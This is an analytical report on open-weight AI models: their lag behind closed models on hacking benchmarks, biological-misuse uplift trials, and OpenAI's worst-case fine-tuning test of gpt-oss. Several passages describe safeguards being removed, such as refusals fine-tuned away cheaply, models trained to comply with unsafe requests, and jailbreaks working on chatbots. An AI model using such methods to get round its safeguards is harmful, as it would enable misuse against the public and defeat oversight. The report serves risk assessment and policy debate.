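| AISI, unpublished 2025 tests | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
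| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 overall, about 4 for hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of general tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

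The choice of tasks makes the largest difference. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them for their results, and two of them use questions that are not public. Some of its scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
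|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract visual puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

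DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and far behind it on the rest. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. That cannot explain the whole pattern, because the hacking puzzles are public too. Scores on the first three benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to lead.

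Z.ai's models show the same pattern. The company described GLM-5.2's programming ability as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There would be no lag on that test alone, but Barry's broader index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

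Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's maths tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it probably underestimated open models slightly. The number of tokens a model may use can matter far more. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress, as much as the longest lag in the table. An attacker with a cheap open model can also afford a large token budget, though it won't always help. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

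The choice of dates adds further uncertainty. AI companies do not always release their most capable models, so a lag measured from public releases understates how far open models trail the best models in existence. The result also depends on when testers measure the lag. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, compared "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If Epoch AI counted back from October, its figure includes the roughly two months since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from that announcement instead would give four to five months, which would agree with AISI's figure for the short hacking tasks.

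A reasonable estimate of the lag is four to five months for public benchmarks and short tasks, and six to eight months for long tasks and private tests, which are closer to what an attacker would have to do. These estimates don't apply to biology, which AISI and Epoch AI's hacking index did not test.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best evidence of how the lag has changed comes from comparing estimates by the same tester, and the results are mixed. AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in the spring and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly, from 3.5 months to four, but it had changed its method and the earlier figure had a wide margin of error.

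The lag has also varied widely around its average. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in July 2024, so for a few weeks there was no lag. Then in September OpenAI released its first reasoning models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis based on unusual machine-learning tasks, found that open models had still not caught up with them 11 months later. DeepSeek-R1 had matched o1 on maths tests during that time, but not on these tasks.

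The hacking ability of closed models made a similar jump in April 2026. AISI writes that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements it had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched only closed models from before that jump, so AISI warns that the shorter lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will make the same jump. Three months later, Kimi K3 had not made it. By October, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of March or April, around the time of the jump.

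Mozilla's figures suggest that open models, which lag closed ones by 4.4 months, would overtake them in about 11 months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The forecast is fragile because both rates come from fitting curves to a small number of models, and because a developer cannot easily overtake closed models by training on their outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training on closed models' outputs on a large scale, according to Axios.

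On 1 September the best open model was only three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Closed models then advanced again with new releases in the autumn. In October Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166 on a different index, Epoch AI's general index, slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Barry's hacking index in mid-October, and Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

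### What open models cost to use

AISI compared the costs of an open model and an older closed model of similar ability on hacking tasks that both solved every time. It used each developer's advertised prices.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. However, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was then seven months old and had never been the best at hacking.

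These comparisons are with expensive closed models. CAISI looked for the cheapest American model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro and chose GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Open models can also be expensive. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than four times the $3.48 DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro.

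The prices above are for models that someone else runs. A person who wants to avoid all monitoring needs private hardware, and the most capable open models are too large for most people to run. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models for consumer graphics cards match the best closed models within about a year. So a year is a better guide to the lag than four to eight months for an individual working at home, though a criminal group that can rent servers does not have to wait as long.

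### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders a chance to prepare. When a closed model becomes much better at finding security flaws, its developer can give it to software companies and security teams while monitoring everyone else's use. These defenders can then find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model with the same ability and no enforceable safeguards. On this view, a lag of four to seven months is valuable but short. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

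The argument assumes that defenders can get access to the closed model, find the flaws, write the fixes and install them everywhere before attackers get an equivalent open model. Suppose the lag is five months. A software company gets access after one month and takes two more to find and fix a flaw. A customer who installs updates promptly is safe with nearly two months to spare. A hospital that updates its systems every six months could remain exposed until the ninth month, four months after attackers get the open model.

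Real defenders do differ this much. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A published patch can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn such patches into working attacks before users had received the update.

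A large number of flaws can overwhelm even quick defenders. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that some people in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the risks of AI-assisted hacking began to materialise, and expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. He cited a report that emergency response teams were under strain, but thought this looked like the system working, since more people and money were going into repairs. The system can be working while teams are under strain, but a lag of a few months helps only if defenders clear the backlog of flaws faster than new models add to it.

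The lag also doesn't help defenders who cannot get access to the closed models, the problem that Mistral's chief scientist raised. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this argument is overstated and that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

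Each side has a point about a different kind of defender. A well-staffed technology company can use an open model the day it comes out, and may gain more from it than it loses. A small hospital gains little from the weights and needs the extra months. Developers could give such organisations more time by offering access before they publish the weights, as Z.ai began to do with selected security partners for GLM-5.3. This works only if the slowest users receive the partners' fixes before attackers get the weights.

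## Whether open weights add to the risk of biological attacks

An open model adds to the risk of a biological attack if it helps someone do something they could not do with existing tools. Researchers have tested this on volunteers since 2023, with mixed results. People with a language model answer difficult biology questions far better than people with only a search engine. But in the largest laboratory trial, run in 2025, people with a model were no more likely to finish the work than people without one. Most of the experiments used closed models, so conclusions about open models are partly inferred, and they also depend on which existing tools are used as the baseline.

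### The six steps of a marginal risk assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for judging marginal risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of Heron, an invented model. All the numbers below are also invented.

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here it is small groups without laboratory training who try to make and release a known pathogen. Suppose 100 groups try over ten years.
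2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. A group must make a sound plan, obtain the materials and get the laboratory work right. With only the internet, suppose the chances are 20%, 10% and 2%. Multiplied together they give 0.04% per attempt, or 0.04 expected successes in 100 attempts.
3. Describe the existing defences. Suppliers check orders, which is why only 10% of groups obtain the materials. Heron does not change this.
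4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Suppose tests show that Heron raises the chance of a sound plan to 60% and of success in the laboratory to 3%. The expected number of successes is then 100 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.18, so Heron adds 0.14.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. If suppliers tightened their checks so that only 5% of groups got the materials, the total would halve to 0.09. That is still more than twice the original risk.
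6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The calculation assumes that Heron does not tempt more groups to try. If it doubled the number of attempts, it would double the expected successes too.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each about a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six by itself showed an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. The procedure does not always favour release. They found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators, because people can fine-tune these models to make sexual images of a particular person and run the models on a phone.

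They also acknowledged that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the benefits against the added risk, and it leaves out threats nobody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Heron's added risk of 0.14 is measured against a world where groups have only the internet. By the time a developer releases a model, other open models usually exist. Suppose those models already give a group a 50% chance of a sound plan and a 3% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. Suppose also that a closed model is as capable as Heron and has safeguards that stop nine groups in ten.

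| Baseline | Expected successes without Heron | Added by Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| Existing open models | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Guarded closed model, with no open models | 0.054 | 0.126 |
| Guarded closed model, alongside existing open models | 0.153 | 0.027 |

In the third row, 10 groups get past the safeguards and have a 0.18% chance of success with Heron, while the other 90 rely on the internet and have a 0.04% chance. In the fourth, those 90 groups use an existing open model instead and have a 0.15% chance. The closed model's safeguards then make little difference, though they would matter more if open models lagged further behind.

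A critic of open release can therefore choose the first or third row, and a defender the second or fourth, even if they agree on what Heron can do.

### The MIT exercise with an altered Llama 2

The best-known early experiment on an open model took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described it in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus and to make their pretended bad intentions obvious.

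Participants typed requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B. Meta's chat version usually refused, while a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had a complete plan, although one person came very close. The altered model's mistakes and invented references wasted a lot of the participants' time.

The researchers treated the version that refused as a stand-in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

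Critics objected that the study had no control group of people using only a search engine. Without one, it could measure how fine-tuning changed a model's refusals, but not what either version of Llama added to a search engine. The essay *Propaganda or Science* traced the biological evidence in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, and found that most of it rested on this kind of uncontrolled experiment. Kapoor and colleagues noted that accurate information about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet. A member of the study team later accepted that the results did not show an increased risk from the open models of 2023, but maintained that more capable ones would increase it.

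The study's evidence about refusals is stronger. Removing them cost about $200, while Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 70B would cost $3 million to $6 million. They also spent about $20 fine-tuning the altered model on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it. In 2023, at least, removing a model's refusals was much easier than teaching it more biology.

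### Planning exercises with a control group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack planning with and without a language model, which the MIT exercise had not done. At the research organisation RAND, 15 three-person teams each planned an attack in a fictional scenario. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Each team had up to 80 hours, according to AI CERTs, and experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale.

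In RAND's study, the teams with models did not do significantly better than those without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, gives the p-value as 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would still occur by chance 64% of the time.

OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 participants and GPT-4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the result as at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

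Walsh (2024) warned against treating RAND's study and another from the same period as conclusive, because both had serious limitations. With 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a large effect. The models tested also date from 2023, and the best models available have improved greatly since.

### Better answers on a screen

By 2025, language models had a large effect on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight test sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several closed models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

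Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not a language model, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The sample of 57 people is smaller than it looks, because ten of them answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. Still, even the low end of the confidence interval is a large gain.

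The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. Novices who could not judge an answer sometimes failed to get the model's best answer, or got it and did not use it.

### No clear gain in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, and had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant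 ones.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models more than doubling a novice's chance of completing all three, or cutting it to about a quarter.

The partial results favour the group with models. On one core task, 69% of those with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74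 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Smaller studies have also had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence of uplift. The second's results favoured the group with AI, but the trial was too small to be reliable. Planning trials that year gave clearer results. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because of the results of its own trials.

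### Why a good answer is not enough

A test question states the problem and usually has one correct answer. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it to the model, judge whether the advice is sound and carry it out by hand. A mistake at any point can ruin days of work. A better chance of success at one stage also adds little to the overall chance when the other stages are hard. If someone has a 70% chance of succeeding at one stage and a 20% chance at each of two others, the overall chance is 2.8%. Raising the 70% to 90% increases the overall chance to only 3.6%.

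Among other things, the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model.

Bad advice was also a problem. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The non-profit SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

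A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, though it will not improve a novice's manual skills. If errors in the advice caused much of the failure, repeating the trial with newer models could therefore produce a less reassuring result.

Newer models do score much higher. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices who used models in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 28%. Hindustan Times reports that by May 2026, the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. SecureBio has since found that a model awaiting release did better than any other it had tested.

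### Refusals in open and closed models

Active Site tested only closed models, which open models have probably surpassed since. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out a year after the Active Site trial began. It judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Attackers can fine-tune refusals away, so the lack of refusals matters most when people use the model as Z.ai published it. A model may attempt every task and still give wrong answers, so the refusal rate alone does not measure uplift.

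Closed models were not well guarded in 2025 either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from models with their safeguards on. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies said several chatbots still gave detailed help with planning an attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence" and that known jailbreaks worked on some of the chatbots.

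If nearly anyone can get past a closed model's safeguards, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds little risk. But developers of closed models can still respond to misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their protections in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic announced it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting.

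### Whether information is what attackers lack

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Experts quoted by SFist agree that an attack would still take considerable skill beyond a chatbot's instructions. On this view, governments should focus on the hard parts, which are obtaining the materials and doing the laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks today's chatbots have a fairly limited effect on biological risk.

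The main reply is that a language model does more than retrieve information. It can explain a method at the user's level, suggest why an attempt failed and, unlike a search engine, raise problems the user had not considered. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

The answer may also depend on the attacker. The large trials recruited novices, who have the most to learn and are the least likely to succeed. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble one kind of virus. These researchers would gain little from a lesson in basic technique, but might benefit from help with planning or with an unfamiliar step. They are far fewer than novices, and each would need less help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about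 AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise.

Chatbots may also help people use more specialised tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run biological design software for their users and explain the results in ordinary language. Most of that software is open source and has no safeguards. A trial that tested a language model alone would miss any such help.

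The evidence favours the view that information alone was not enough for novices using mid-2025 models, but that evidence is much weaker for trained people and newer models.

Defences outside the model work whichever view is right. RAND recommends several layers: restricting access, screening orders for dangerous materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Publishing weights weakens access restrictions and much of the detection of misuse, but suppliers can screen an order without knowing which model the customer used. Developers can also try to keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Even so, Anthropic's chief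 executive, Dario Amodei, argues that biological attacks are especially hard to defend against.

### Many small increases

Comparing each new model only with its rivals, as Christopher Manning did with LLaMA and Falcon, can hide a large total increase in risk. In the invented example, Heron raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.15 to 0.18, a fifth more than with existing open models. If eight successive releases each raised it by a fifth, the expected number would grow by a factor of 1.2<sup>8</sup>, or about 4.3, to 0.64.

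Trials would probably not detect the individual increases. In the Active Site trial, about 6.6% of novices without models completed the core work. A trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in that rate. Detecting a doubling would require more than 300 per group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

A recent trial shows both difficulties. The developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 before releasing Beam in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which ten novices per model each wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, without knowing which model they were using. Experts had identified 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. Reflection states that the study included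 no laboratory work and that its results were not statistically significant.

The comparison with Kimi K3 does not measure how much help Kimi K3 itself gave beyond what the internet already offered. The low scores are somewhat more informative, since 17 of the 20 novices made no progress with either model. But the trial was too small to reveal much about the rare person who would do well, who matters most to this risk.

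The right baseline depends partly on who is deciding. A single company controls only its own releases, so existing open models are a reasonable baseline for the immediate effect of its decision. A government that sets rules for every developer can influence the whole series of releases, so it should also ask how far the risk has risen above that of the internet alone. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The cautious company's restraint then achieves little, and the published model becomes part of the baseline for everyone else.

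Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open models act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models, because they cannot rely on deployment safeguards. A developer could also compare its model with the best existing open model and with the internet alone, keeping the internet baseline the same for every release. The comparison with the open model would measure the immediate effect of releasing the new one, and the comparison with the internet would show a gradual increase in risk that no single release had caused.

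## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with its closed model o3. It also compared the biology copy with Chinese open models. OpenAI released the models because the altered copies stayed below its threshold for severe risk and the biology copy was at most slightly ahead of the other open models. The test was far more informative than counting refusals. The rule for deciding whether to release is easier to fault, because each new open model raises the level that the next one may reach.

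### The models and OpenAI's reasons for publishing them

Both models are mixtures of experts, released under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, with 5.1 billion active per token, and 20.9 billion for the smaller one, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about half a byte each, so the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, about 7% of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

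OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model, on core reasoning tests. Even gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, matching the score DeepSeek had reported for R1, a model 32 times its size. But both gpt-oss models are weak at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% right and gpt-oss-20b 6.7%, compared with 30.1% for R1. Web search can make up for some of this weakness, and OpenAI's safety test allowed for that.

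Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted in January 2025, after R1's success, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to open competitors. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI described models as a form of soft power and said it hoped other countries would build on American ones. It also mentioned institutions whose data cannot leave the country. The release revealed few of OpenAI's trade secrets because, as Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in Goldman's article, the models used only publicly known design components.

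OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July he announced a second delay to allow more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

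### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves to estimate the harm it could do. Developers of other open models had made such estimates by reporting how often the released version refused dangerous requests. The OpenAI researchers object that determined attackers will fine-tune the model first.

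OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rent assumed above for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, so this attacker lacks a developer's skill more than a developer's money.

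The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and its general ability stayed the same. They then trained one copy further on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and kept the altered weights private.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the level called High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so a model no better than o3 should be below it too. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a person might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

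### What the altered models could do

The open rivals in this table are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The result for hacking puzzles and the expert score for unpublished procedures are from the model card. The other figures are from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
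| Faults in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
| Four further biology tests, run with SecureBio | – | Level on average | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | – | 3 points lower | Not compared |
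| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

In biology, the altered copy was roughly as good as o3 and a little better than the other open models. It beat the expert score only on the long-answer test, where the released version scored zero because it refused. Its one-point lead over o3 on practical know-how is not meaningful, because o3 scores higher on the same test in the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, and the confidence intervals on some tests are several points wide. OpenAI had also filtered some biology out of the pre-training data, with little visible effect.

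Training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model already attempted every task, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching downloaded software for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

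OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so it probably overstated its own model's lead, which strengthens the case for release. Other limitations of the test weaken that case. The specialist training data were limited and the agent software was simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more capability from the weights. Anyone who kept a copy can also train it with methods that nobody had in 2025. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "they cannot show that it is safe".

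### How a relative standard can creep upwards

The decision rested on two conclusions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or hacking. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most biology tests at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

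The second answer depended on which other open models were available. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, compared the altered gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the most capable open model, and found gpt-oss generally better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that, with these models available, gpt-oss was no significant advance.

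Suppose testers score dangerous capability from 0 to 100, the High level starts at 70, and the best open model scores 50. Developers publish any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best open one. The first new model scores 54 and becomes the baseline, so the next may score 58, and the fifth may reach the High level at 70. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 4 points, though the rule would have blocked a single jump from 50 to 70.

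OpenAI's first question limits this, since its own model would fail if it reached 70. But the limit applies only to developers who adopt one. If another company publishes a model that scores 74, OpenAI must either hold back a model that scores 72, even though anyone can download a stronger one, or abandon the limit. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump.

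The case for releasing gpt-oss anyway is that withholding it would have prevented very little misuse. An attacker who could not get it in August 2025 could have downloaded Kimi K2, while a clinic that cannot send patient records abroad would have lost a useful American model. This is a good argument about a single release if the alternatives really are equivalent, but benchmark scores alone don't establish that. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which would take up about 520 gigabytes at half a byte each and require seven 80-gigabyte graphics cards, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. Even if gpt-oss did not surpass the most capable open models, it let more people run something close to them. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

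### What outside reviewers could change

In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticised the process. They accept that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible", but object that it compares models with a baseline that keeps changing, relies on the company's own framework and had no external oversight.

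OpenAI gave outside reviewers a draft and unpublished details of the training, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers, who were SecureBio, the AI-testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and built the test from unpublished procedures, so a model could not have seen the answers online. It declined to use stronger agent software in every test because it expected little gain.

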